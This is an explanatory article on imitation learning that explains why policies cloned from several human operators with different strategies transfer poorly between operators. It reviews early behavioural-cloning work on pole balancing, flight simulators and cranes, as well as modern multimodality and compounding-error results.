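# Strategy diversity in imitation learning: why learned policies transfer poorly between human operators

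## What does it mean for a learned policy to transfer between operators?

Imitation learning builds a controller from recordings of people doing a task. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm while a computer records the situation and the person's action at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that reproduces the behaviour, and that rule is used to control the car or arm. Engineers like this approach because such rules are very hard to write by hand.

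Large demonstration datasets usually come from many operators, and skilled operators often do the same task in different ways. A policy fitted to several of them can perform the task worse than a policy fitted to one. It can also predict a new operator's actions poorly or work badly alongside that operator. These failures are separate, so saying that a policy "transfers" between operators means little without saying which of them it avoids.

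### Recordings, policies and cloning

Suppose a driver is following another car and cannot overtake. At each moment, the *state* consists of the follower's speed, the leader's speed and the gap between the cars. The *action* is how hard the follower accelerates or brakes. The driver is the *operator*, a term that also covers pilots, surgeons and people who control a robot from a distance (*teleoperation*, a common way of recording robot data). One recorded drive is a *demonstration*, a sequence of states and actions $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

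*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the standard recipe: cut the demonstrations into $M$ separate pairs of state and action, then adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ until its predictions match the recorded actions as closely as possible on average. If the policy gives a single action $\mu(s, \theta)$, the usual measure of mismatch is the squared distance:

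$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \mu(s_j, \theta) \rVert^2$$

If the policy gives probabilities $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, the mismatch is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the operator took:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j, \theta)$$

The two forms are closer than they look. Let the probabilities for a one-dimensional action follow a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and fixed width $\sigma$. The negative logarithm is then

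$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{(a - \mu(s,\theta))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right),$$

where the $\pi$ under the root is the ordinary number. The last term is constant, so the same $\theta$ minimises both objectives. Squared error therefore fits most naturally when the recorded actions in any one state scatter around a single centre.

Neither formula includes the operator's identity. *Pooling* means training one policy on demonstrations from several operators. In plain cloning, this puts everyone's pairs into the same sum, so operators with longer recordings contribute more pairs and have more weight. If two operators respond to the same state in opposite ways, the sum includes both responses but not the fact that they came from different people.

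### Strategy, skill level and random inconsistency

Competent drivers can follow a car in different ways. In *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017) put fifteen drivers in a simulator with the steering disabled, behind a leader that kept changing speed between 10 and 80 km/h. All of them had the same virtual car and road, and could choose whatever gap felt appropriate. Some stayed close and matched the leader's speed changes with hard, jerky use of the pedals. Others hung back and let the gap absorb the changes. Each driver covered roughly 30 kilometres, and the whole experiment had only one collision, so both ways of driving worked.

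A *strategy* is a consistent way of doing a task that differs from other workable ways. Close following and distant following are different strategies, and pilots can likewise hold the same altitude in different ways. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) gives a robot example in which two people pick up a nut to put it on a peg. One person moves the gripper across the table and then down, while the other moves it down and then across, and neither is likely to have thought about the order.

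A little arithmetic shows what such differences do to the recordings. Suppose that, when the two cars travel at equal speed, a driver's acceleration is

$$a = 0.5\,(h - h^*),$$

where $h$ is the current headway (the time, in seconds, by which the follower trails the leader) and $h^*$ is the headway the driver likes. Give one driver $h^* = 1$ and another $h^* = 3$. At a headway of two seconds the close follower speeds up at 0.5 m/s² and the distant follower slows down at 0.5 m/s². Record many drivers of each kind and the actions for this state form two clusters with little between them. The name for that pattern is *multimodality*. The preferred headway $h^*$ explains it completely, but no sensor records $h^*$. A learner that tries to infer such a quantity from behaviour, and to use it as a stand-in for the strategy, is estimating a *latent strategy variable*.

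*Skill level*, by contrast, is how well an operator does the task, whatever the strategy. Itkonen and colleagues checked whether their drivers' habits merely reflected experience. Lifetime driving distance correlated at only 0.04 with average jerk and −0.20 with average headway, and they interpreted the habits as learned preferences. Fifteen drivers are too few to settle the matter, but the distinction between skill and strategy holds either way, though it depends on how the task is scored. Two drivers who are equally good at avoiding a collision for an hour may differ in fuel use or long-run crash risk, and under a strict enough score, almost any difference in strategy can become a difference in skill.

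Datasets often record operators' skill but not their strategy. Robomimic, a widely used collection of human demonstrations for robot arms, sorts its six operators into pairs labelled "Worse", "Okay" and "Better", according to the Stanford AI Lab. Two "Better" operators may reach for a nut by different routes, which the label doesn't show. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish heterogeneity, meaning differences between equally good behaviours, from suboptimality, meaning poor performance.

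Some variation is *random inconsistency*, as when the same driver, with the same intention, presses the pedal a little harder on one occasion than on the next. This variation has no pattern and averages out as recordings accumulate, whereas the gap between a close follower and a distant one remains however long both drive. Bad habits, such as always braking too late, are also consistent, which is why *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrators of uneven expertise, treats structured suboptimality separately from the random kind.

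The boundary between pattern and noise depends on what the policy can observe. People act on things that the recording leaves out, including, according to the Stanford AI Lab, the control device and their own earlier actions. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) argues that a person teleoperating a robot hand may respond consistently to a cue on the screen, but the demonstrations will look inconsistent if the policy's input lacks that cue. Some of the apparent noise in a dataset is probably strategy based on information the policy doesn't receive.

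### Three tests of transfer

The *solo test*, which requires the least compatibility with other people, measures whether a policy trained on pooled demonstrations can do the task alone. The policy takes the controls, its own actions determine what it meets next, and the experimenter records its *closed-loop success*, the share of trials in which it completes the task. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a test of this type in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They pool demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced teleoperators of a simulated robot, start each trained policy from the same 100 initial states, and record when, if ever, it succeeds. The time limit is part of the definition of success, since a slow policy fails under a short limit and may pass under a long one. The score doesn't depend on whether the policy resembles any particular person. Gao, Gautam and colleagues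 (2026) say in *Physical AI* that robot tasks in general depend on the physical effect of the actions, not their plausibility.

The *prediction test* measures how closely a policy's predictions match the recorded actions of a *new operator*, someone whose recordings were not used in training. The policy does not control the system during the test. At each step, it receives the state the new operator actually reached and predicts an action, then receives the next recorded state whether or not the prediction was right. In a *held-out-operator test*, the experimenter trains on all operators but one and tests on the one left out, and can then repeat this with a different operator left out.

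How the experimenter splits the data matters a good deal. If every tenth demonstration is held out at random, each test recording comes from a person whose other recordings the policy has already seen, so the score is little guide to how the policy would perform on new people. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising driving style, instead splits by person, with 212 drivers for training, 45 for validation and 45 for testing. It reserves another 53 for trials in which the learner first receives a small sample of the new person's driving. It also compares different drivers of the same vehicle model, because a learner could otherwise mistake differences between cars for differences between drivers.

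In the *partner test*, a new operator and the policy act together, either sharing one set of controls or each handling part of a joint task. Much of this work uses Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals in a cramped kitchen. For *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 recruited people each played one round with each of six kinds of artificial partner. They rated, among other things, whether the partner adapted to them and whether it got in their way. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adds questionnaires on workload, trust and how fluent the teamwork felt. Real participants are expensive, so some researchers first use "human proxies", which are policies trained on human demonstrations. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports trials with both proxies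 and people. Proxies have limited value here because they are themselves trained to imitate people, which brings in the same problem that a partner test should expose.

The car example shows how a policy can pass the solo test and fail the prediction test. Suppose training on the pooled drivers produces a policy that obeys the same formula with $h^* = 2$. It follows the leader at a steady two seconds, never collides, and scores full marks on its own. Now take a new operator with $h^* = 1$. Cruising contentedly one second behind the leader, this person leaves the speed alone, while the policy predicts braking at 0.5 m/s². At a headway of one and a half seconds the person accelerates at 0.25 m/s² and the policy predicts braking at 0.25 m/s², so even the direction is wrong. In fact the error is 0.5 m/s² at every headway:

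$$0.5\,(h - 1) - 0.5\,(h - 2) = 0.5$$

More recordings of the original drivers would not shrink the error, because it comes from a difference between their preferences and the new operator's, not from a mistake about how to follow cars. If the new operator had happened to prefer a two-second gap, the same policy would have predicted perfectly, which is a good reason to repeat a held-out-operator test over many people before trusting the result.

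A different problem arises when the same policy shares the pedals with a driver. Each time the driver closes the gap to one second, the policy brakes; the driver presses harder on the gas, and the policy brakes again. Either could have driven the road alone. Good prediction would help but wouldn't be enough, because people change what they do when a partner acts on them, and recordings of solo driving contain none of those reactions. A policy that predicts badly can still work, since a patient driver may adapt to it.

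### Why accurate prediction does not guarantee success

The prediction and solo tests can disagree even when there is only one operator. A policy that predicts that person's actions almost perfectly often can't do what the person does, because the operator's actions produced every state in training and in any test on recordings, whereas the policy's own actions produce the states once it has the controls.

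*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a recorded driver who always keeps close to the middle of the lane. The cloned policy makes a slight error and drifts towards the edge. No demonstration shows what to do there, so the next action is likely to be worse and to carry the car further out, a process called *compounding error*. Slight errors are always possible, and Santana mentions noisy sensors, delays in the controls and demonstrations that cover too few variations of the task as causes.

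Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let a policy make a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states that the expert visits, and let the task last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mistake during the run is at most $T\epsilon$. After the first one the policy may be in unfamiliar territory for the rest of the run, at a cost of up to 1 for each of at most $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives

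$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, a naive count would predict a tenth of a mistake per run. The bound permits an extra cost of 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do show this quadratic growth. They also show when things are milder. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself brings about, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$, then the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. A driver who has come slightly too close can lift off the gas. A robot that has knocked the nut off the table usually has no such remedy.

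These results apply to tasks with a short list of possible actions. The worst case is harsher when actions vary continuously, as pedal pressure and joint angles do. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some problems the execution error of any smooth, deterministic imitator exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the system damps out small disturbances by itself and the expert is perfectly regular. One way around their theorem is to have the policy predict an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions, and carry it out before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently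 long chunks prevent the exponential growth when the system is stable without feedback. Compounding error can occur with a single operator, so it may be the only reason a pooled policy fails the solo test. Measuring what the mixing added requires a comparison with a policy trained on one person.

Testing a policy on recorded demonstrations can also hide a failure that involves no gradual drift. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and scored them on 25 demonstrations kept out of training. The policy with the lowest prediction error completed the task in only 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest pose. Its training demonstrations still included the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved, and a policy that stays still at the rest pose receives the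 same image again and so continues to stay still. The held-out demonstrations could not expose this failure because the demonstrator eventually moved in every one. Cowling scored that policy over a shorter stretch of future actions than the others, which lowers its error, but prediction error was also a poor guide to success in a fairer comparison. Two other policies, trained on 200 demonstrations and scored over equal stretches, had nearly identical errors of 4.98 and 5.11, yet one succeeded in 38% of trials and the other in 73%. Almost all of that difference came from how often the arm started to move.

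## What did early work on pole balancers, pilots and crane operators find?

Researchers have built controllers from recordings of people since the early 1960s. The first tasks were small, such as keeping a pole upright, flying a simulated Cessna round a fixed course and swinging a container from a dock onto a ship. Many of the resulting policies were lists of readable rules, so readers can often see which habits a clone took from its operator. By 1992, one group was keeping each pilot's recordings separate because pilots can fly the same route in different ways.

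### Balancing a pole

In the pole-balancing task, a pole is hinged to a cart and the operator keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right. Šuc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, name Donaldson as probably the first to build a controller from an operator's behaviour. Donaldson's studies of people balancing things began to appear in 1960. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained Adaline, an early artificial neuron, to make the same left-or-right choices as a teacher. In 1969 Chambers and Michie had a person and a program cooperate on a learning task, and Šuc and Bratko regard this as the first time a real-time control skill was captured as rules.

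Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie returned to pole balancing in 1990. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, counts their work as the first demonstration of behavioural cloning proper. They found that a clone can control the system better than the person it copies, which is known as the *clean-up effect*. An operator's recordings contain stray actions, some from inconsistency and some that correct an earlier lapse of attention. A learning program that discards rules based on only a few examples tends to discard these stray actions too, so the clone behaves like a steadier version of the operator. According to Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, clones had by then occasionally outperformed their originals in every task tried.

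A program that discards rare examples has no grounds for removing a consistent difference of strategy, since each operator leaves plenty of examples behind.

Bratko also describes an experiment in which the clone worked and yet didn't behave like its operator. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart and pole without knowing what it was. They saw only four bars, which stood for the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$, and they could push with a force of 10 newtons in either direction. The simulator ran at an eighth of normal speed and each student had 150 trials. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write down what they did as a computer program. After about a week they had many versions of some 30 lines each, and none could complete the task. Classical control theory does it in one line:

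$$F = 10 \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(k_1 x + k_2 \dot{x} + k_3 \theta + k_4 \dot{\theta}\right),$$

where the four $k$ are fixed weights.

One of the two students, Andrej Zalar, then recorded two careful runs of his own and gave them to a learning program, which produced several working controllers, or clones. Bratko compared one of these clones with Zalar. Zalar typically kept pushing in the same direction for five to eight time steps. The clone reversed direction about five times as often as he did, and its runs looked more like those of the one-line formula than like his. The solo test score alone would not have shown this difference.

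Bratko blamed the form in which the learner received the data. The students had said that they paid attention to how long a variable had been moving in one direction, but the controller had only the four current values. He replaced each number with its sign, added the previous push as an input, and removed the moments when nothing had changed, which left about 100 of the original 999. The new rules were easy to read. A controller that is pushing left keeps doing so while the pole rotates left and as it comes back up, until the pole is upright or slightly before. The rules for pushing right are the mirror image. The rules don't specify exactly when to switch direction, and Bratko found that switching slightly earlier or later makes the cart drift one way or the other, so the operator can steer it indirectly. Much of what was distinctive about Zalar's control seems to have been in its timing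 and in his memory of what he had just done.

### Three pilots and three autopilots

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) applied the method to a flight simulator. They began with 20 volunteers and continued with three pilots, who each flew the same flight plan 30 times. A flight could produce up to 1,000 control actions, so the full dataset had about 90,000 events.

The flight plan had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out and fly to a set distance, turn right, turn left back towards the runway, line up with it, descend, and land. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how the recordings became an autopilot. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator logged the new control settings with the aircraft's state from slightly earlier, to allow for the pilot's reaction time. A filter then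 removed the many intermediate stick positions logged each time the pilot pushed the stick out and let it return.

For each stage the researchers built four *decision trees*, for the elevators (which pitch the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off had only two questions. If the nose was more than 4 degrees up, the tree held the pitch level. Otherwise, if the aircraft was moving, it pulled back hard. Because the autopilot reproduced the pilot's reaction delay, the nose usually kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to where the pilot's own take-offs ended up.

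A complete autopilot thus contained 28 trees, with hand-written code to switch between stages. The researchers pruned each tree more and more until it could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest version that still worked. They saw the clean-up effect again, since the autopilots flew very smoothly.

The learning program, C4.5, could only choose among named categories, so the researchers divided the continuous stick and thrust settings into ranges such as "pitch up 1" and "pitch up 5". They chose the ranges separately for each pilot, based on how often that pilot used each setting. Shiraz and Sammut, in *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning*, point out that reaction time also varies between people, and within one person according to how familiar the task is. They nevertheless used one second throughout and cite the 1992 experiment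 as their model.

Assuming the same reaction delay for every pilot can make identical strategies look different. Suppose two pilots climb at 20 feet per second and both decide to level off when they see 1,960 feet. One reacts after one second, at 1,980 feet, and the other after two seconds, at 2,000 feet. If the log pairs each action with the state one second earlier, it records 1,960 feet for the first pilot and 1,980 for the second, so a learner would infer different rules even though both pilots used the same one.

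The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because pilots can fly the same plan using different strategies. Bain and Sammut give the example of holding altitude. An aircraft flying with its nose level climbs when it speeds up, because speed increases lift, so a pilot can hold altitude by making small changes to the throttle. Bain and Sammut call this the preferred way. A pilot can also leave the throttle alone and keep nudging the nose up and down with the elevators.

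Pooling the pilots' data would have been especially awkward for this design, because the program learned each control's tree separately. Suppose that some pilots held altitude with the throttle and others with the elevators. The throttle tree might have learned from the elevator users to do nothing when the aircraft sank a little, while the elevator tree learned the same from the throttle users. The autopilot would then have made no correction, although each pilot did. With other proportions in the data, both trees might have corrected at once and overshot. These failures are hypothetical. Sammut and colleagues worried enough about strategy differences to keep the pilots' data separate, but they report no measured comparison between their three autopilots and a pooled one, and neither do Sammut's later accounts of the experiment.

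The 1992 paper also says that "good pilots are bad", which makes sense if one thinks of the pilot as a teacher. Sammut explains in his 1996 review that in still air, a pilot who has reached the right altitude and heading need do nothing more. The log records an event only when a control changes, so a pilot who rarely strays off course produces few examples of how to get back. A clumsier pilot strays more often and so produces more of these examples, provided the corrections are sound. An operator's skill is therefore a poor guide to how much a learner can get from the recordings.

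### Cranes and a production line

A container crane's load swings because it hangs on a rope from a moving trolley. Beginners drive slowly and wait for the swing to die down. An experienced operator starts the trolley, slows it so that the load overtakes it, and then speeds up to catch the load just above the target. In Urbančič and Bratko's 1994 study, volunteers practised on a simulator with two controls, a horizontal force on the trolley and a force along the rope. Sammut reports that six of them saw a moving picture of the crane and six saw only instruments showing the six variables that describe its state. The second group did just as well as the first, even though they didn't know they were controlling a crane. Sammut concludes that a mental picture of the physics gave no advantage.

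*Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes in more detail six volunteers who used the instrument version. Each had 200 trials, or about eight to ten hours of practice, and was not allowed to watch the others. They had to bring all six columns into their target zones within three minutes and keep them there for eight seconds. All six eventually succeeded, but their strategies differed noticeably. Some drove fast, which made the load swing widely and required delicate balancing at the end. Others avoided hard acceleration and were slower but more reliable. Which volunteers were more skilled depends on how much weight one gives to failed trials. All six had the same display and instructions, so the different strategies must have come from how each person learned.

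Urbančič then brought the six volunteers together to compare strategies, which resembles pooling, and gave each another 50 trials. Two improved significantly. One cut his best time from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds and his average from 136.77 to 120.20. He said he had kept his strategy and picked up one numerical detail he had been missing. Another volunteer didn't improve at all and said she got confused when she tried to mix her own way of controlling the crane with other people's instructions. She had never settled on a consistent strategy, so her case can't show that the mixing caused the trouble.

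A second series with a physical model of a crane gave much the same results. Six new volunteers learned to build up a swing to 10 degrees and then damp it to under 1 degree. After they exchanged advice, this time using simple drawings of each person's strategy, one improved by 13.5% and another by 20%. A third did not improve, and he thought this was because he was already too used to his own way. Details seem to pass fairly easily between operators who work alike, but whole strategies much less so, though a dozen people are too few to establish this.

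The differences between crane operators also affected cloning. Urbančič and Bratko used *regression trees*, which are decision trees that output numbers rather than categories, so they did not have to divide the forces into ranges. Some of their clones outperformed the operators they were trained on. But the trees had trouble controlling the swing as the trolley neared its goal, and Šuc and Bratko write that slow, conservative recordings were "by far most useful" for this kind of cloning. The fast operators relied on exact timing, which the trees reproduced badly. Again the fastest operators were not the best ones to clone, but this may have been due more to regression trees than to the operators, because Šuc and Bratko later got their best results from the fastest operator by changing the method.

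Kerr and Kibira cloned the decisions of a person who scheduled labour in a telephone factory. According to Sammut's review, they logged every decision to move workers between stations in a simulation of the plant and collected examples from 200 shifts. They built a separate set of trees for each of four workstations and divided each shift into a beginning, a middle and an end, because the scheduler used different strategies at different times. On 25 simulated shifts with random variations, the clone achieved significantly better throughput than a scheduler built with traditional optimisation, and it did at least as well as the person. This is a strong result for a clone of one operator, but the experiment offers no evidence about pooling examples from several.

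### Why the clones were brittle

Sammut writes that both the flight rules and the crane rules couldn't cope with much variation in the starting conditions or with disturbances along the way. Success in one attempt at learning was also hard to repeat in the next. Šuc and Bratko report that typically well under half of the clones worked. Clones therefore often failed even when they were learned from a single operator.

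Part of the cause was that good operators' recordings contained few recoveries. In 1994, Arentz addressed this by adding random disturbances such as turbulence to the simulator during training. The pilots had to keep correcting, so the logs contained many examples of recovery, and the resulting rules coped with varied conditions. This early remedy for compounding error gives a clone examples of more of the situations its operator can handle, but it doesn't make different operators correct in the same way.

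Michie and Camacho (1994) cloned the pilot of a simulated F-16 fighter, and in their abstract they were optimistic about rules that deliver "behaviours similar to those of the original" expert. But in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil (2001) wrote that the F-16 experiments and the 1992 flights had both produced very complicated controllers that lacked robustness. They suspected that the earlier clones were implausible models of a person, because such a clone has to store a control setting for every range of situations.

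Their alternative copies the pilot's corrections, using two trees. The first decides whether the current situation calls for a change. If it does, the second decides how far to move the control from its current position, and the controller waits to see the effect before acting again. Camacho provided the data by flying 90 level left turns in an F-16 simulator, each with a new target altitude, bank angle and final heading. Half of the flights went into training. With C4.5, the new controller flew all 90 turns without a crash. A version built with another program, CART, which can combine several variables in one question, showed the clean-up effect by holding the aircraft closer to its targets than Camacho had. On the 45 flights kept out of training, it strayed from the target altitude by an average of 14 feet, compared with his 21, and from the target bank angle by 0.4 degrees, compared with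 his 0.71. All the flights were Camacho's own, so the test doesn't show whether the method works for other pilots.

Shiraz and Sammut let the pilot repair the rules. When the autopilot did something wrong, the pilot could pause the flight, look up the rule responsible and add an exception. If the reason was too hard to put into words, the pilot could take over, and a learning program would add new rules from a recording of that flying. This brought back some of the conscious knowledge, especially about goals, that cloning was meant to do without.

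### From copying actions to learning goals

The early clones mapped situations to actions and had no representation of the operator's goals. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft has to climb, and can use either the throttle or the nose to do it. Because a clone has learned only the actions, it can't find another way to reach the same goal in an unfamiliar situation. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie complained that machine learning had neglected goals and subgoals because of its preoccupation with raw performance.

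Stirling's CHURPS system of 1995 went furthest towards explicit knowledge. An expert gave each control a number between 0 and 1 for its influence on each goal, such as airspeed or altitude. For a large error the system used the control with the most influence, and for a small one it first tried a control with less. It worked out plans for every combination of errors, including cases in which a control had failed, and then compressed the plans into decision trees. Because CHURPS stored the goal separately and had a rule for choosing between controls, it could hold two ways of reaching the same goal without confusing them. Bain and Sammut report that it flew more smoothly and robustly than the clones had, but it required more work from the expert. For the large left turn, the expert had previously specified only where the turn began and ended, but now also had to specify a bank of 25 degrees,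 give or take 2, and similar ranges for pitch, airspeed and climb.

Bain and Sammut wanted the same robustness with less advice. Their method, GRAIL, learns two sets of rules from the operator's recordings. *Effects rules* describe what the controls do to the aircraft: an elevator setting of −0.19, for instance, raises the nose at a speed of 1 in the simulator's units. *Goals rules* describe what the operator seems to be aiming for in a given situation. About five times a second, the controller then goes through these steps:

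1. It reads the current state of the aircraft.
2. It applies the goals rules to obtain target values, such as a target angle for the nose.
3. If a target is itself a control setting, such as full throttle, it applies that setting.
4. Otherwise it works out what change is needed and looks for the effects rule whose result comes closest.
5. It applies the control setting in that rule and records what it did.

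One learned set of goals rules, for instance, sets the target nose angle to 40 when the aircraft is climbing out at 1,950 feet. If the nose is at 39, the required change is 1, and the controller picks the effects rule with the elevator setting of −0.19. At 1,999 feet the target drops to 20 and the aircraft begins to level off.

The rules were much shorter than before, as the comparison in Bain and Sammut shows:

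| Stage | Method | Lines of code | Recorded flights | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Original cloning | 221 | 30 | 1,804 |
| Take-off | GRAIL | 65 | 1 | 1,014 |
| Landing | Original cloning | 8,542 | 30 | 8,428 |
| Landing | GRAIL | 680 | 5 | 3,072 |

The drop from 30 flights to one overstates the reduction in training data, because GRAIL sampled the flight at regular intervals and so got far more examples from it than the older method, which recorded only changes of control. GRAIL made a reasonable approach to the runway but had not yet landed the aircraft, as the original method had. Its shorter landing code does not yet make up for this. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL to be more robust to new starting conditions but said they still had to show it.

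Separating goals from effects is attractive when pilots hold altitude in different ways, because an aircraft responds to the throttle in the same way whoever moves it. Effects rules learned from different pilots should therefore agree, and most of the disagreement should move into the goals rules. Methods developed much later to separate a shared task from each operator's strategy rest on a similar hope. But GRAIL also learned the effects from the operator's recordings, and a pilot who never holds altitude with the throttle provides little evidence of what small throttle changes do. Bain and Sammut compared methods rather than pilots.

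Šuc and Bratko made a related split for the crane. They learned the *trajectory*, meaning the relations between position, speed and swing that the operator seemed to maintain, and separately a model of how the crane responds to forces. For the fastest operator, a program that searches for equations gave this desired trolley speed:

$$\dot{X}_{\text{des}} = 0.902 - 0.0018X^2 + 0.090X + 0.050\phi,$$

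where $X$ is the trolley's position, from 0 at the start to 60 at the goal, and $\phi$ is the angle of the rope. The terms in $X$ make the trolley speed up for somewhat less than half of the way and then slow down. The last term makes it go faster when the rope angle increases, which damps the swing, and this was the skill that all but the most experienced operator lacked.

Šuc and Bratko then kept only the directions of these relations and dropped the numbers. They generated 90 controllers with random curves that rose and fell in the right places, and 75 finished the task within the three-minute limit. When they also required the controllers to move fast and smoothly, all 180 versions succeeded, averaging 48 seconds compared with 51 for the fastest human run. The strategy mattered much more than the exact figures. Starting the trolley or the rope in a different position didn't lower the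 success rate. Faster operators usually gave better trajectories under this method, so the earlier advantage of slow recordings disappeared. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Šuc and Bratko analyse the learner's error and offer a plausible reason why the split usually beats direct copying.

Flight research took the same direction. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) built clones that learned the goals of each manoeuvre separately from the skill of reaching them, and allowed for the pilots' reaction times and their habit of anticipating the next goal. The clones flew in turbulence and applied what they had learned to a flight path with new manoeuvres. Isaac and Sammut report no test with a new pilot in their abstract.

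Šuc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, recorded three pilots flying a circuit in a simulated training aircraft, through eight square "windows" in the sky and back to the runway. Their controller chooses its action by looking one step ahead:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; \mathrm{diff}\big(\mathrm{model}(s, a'),\ \mathrm{trajectory}\big).$$

The controller predicts the next state for each possible action $a'$ and takes the action whose result lies closest to the operator's trajectory. In the simplest version, the trajectory specifies a bank angle of −1.8 times the angle to the next window. If the window is 2 degrees to the left, the aircraft should bank 3.6 degrees to the left. With the wings level and an airspeed of 100, the learned model of the aircraft predicts a bank of $2.773\,s_x - 0.145$ degrees one second later for a sideways stick position of $s_x$, so the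 controller sets $s_x$ to about −1.25.

The learned rules differed between pilots. From some recordings, the program learned to set the pitch according to the height of the next window alone. A more experienced pilot also used the flaps, which change the lift, and the pitch rule learned from his recordings included them. Šuc and colleagues picked ten clones that used his strategy and had completed the original circuit, and tested them in harder conditions. All ten flew the circuit in turbulence, and eight completed a changed route with a right-hand climbing turn that no pilot had demonstrated. These counts include flights that missed up to three windows by less than 100 feet.

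Šuc and colleagues note that a good pilot uses the throttle to control climb and descent, but their own pilots rarely adjusted it, and neither did the clones. Learning a goal had made the clones more robust, but they still copied their pilots' habits. With recordings from three pilots, Šuc and colleagues could have run a held-out-operator test by learning from two pilots and predicting the third. They instead report tests in turbulence and on the new route.

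*Transfer of Control Skill by Machine Learning* (Bratko and Urbančič, 1997) includes "a way of combining skill from several operators" among the recent work it discusses. Morales and Sammut met the underlying difficulty of combining skill when they cloned flying skills, because their learner could produce several conflicting actions for the same state. They resolved these conflicts by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries the candidate actions in the simulator and keeps those that work best. A policy learned this way can pass the solo test without any record of which pilot preferred which action, so it would be of little use for predicting any one pilot.

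## Why does mixing strategies produce a worse policy?

The 1992 flight researchers kept each pilot's recordings separate because they expected mixing them to cause trouble, but they never measured the effect. Guo and colleagues found that mixing can hurt even when the operators are skilled. A policy trained on two of robomimic's "Better" operators succeeded less often than policies trained on one of them alone. Several faults can produce this result, some in how the policy chooses its actions and others in what the recordings lack. A change that fixes one fault can leave another in place or even cause it.

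### Averaging two good actions

Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead of a robot, at sideways position 0. Some operators pass it on the left, at −1, and the rest pass it on the right, at +1. If a share $p$ of the recordings go left, a policy that always steers to position $a$ has an expected squared error of

$$L(a) = p\,(a+1)^2 + (1-p)\,(a-1)^2.$$

The error is smallest at $a = 1-2p$, where it equals $4p(1-p)$. More recordings don't remove this error, because the operators really do act differently. If they split evenly, the action with the smallest error is 0, and the policy drives into the obstacle. Always passing on the left would be safe, but its error is 2, compared with 1 for the action that crashes.

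An uneven split is less dangerous. If the obstacle extends half a unit to each side, the policy hits it whenever $p$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. When nine operators in ten go left, the policy steers to −0.8 and gets past.

The problem can arise without human teachers. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) studies clones of a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Where several actions are equally good, the solver may return any of them, depending on where its search begins. A clone trained with squared error tends towards their mean, which can be far from all of them. Gao and colleagues point out that predicting action chunks doesn't help, because averaging a whole path round the left of an obstacle with a whole path round the right gives a path straight into it.

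Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this in four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 distinct routes. A policy that gave a single averaged path failed every trial in all four. It also failed every trial on a surgical robot whose demonstrations showed two ways of grasping tissue. Another policy lost one of the two grasps during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. A policy tested on its own therefore needs only one workable strategy, but losing the other would matter if the policy had to predict an operator who used it.

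Averaging is harmless when every blend of good actions is also good. For example, averaging the policies of the two drivers who prefer headways of one and three seconds gives a policy that follows safely at two seconds.

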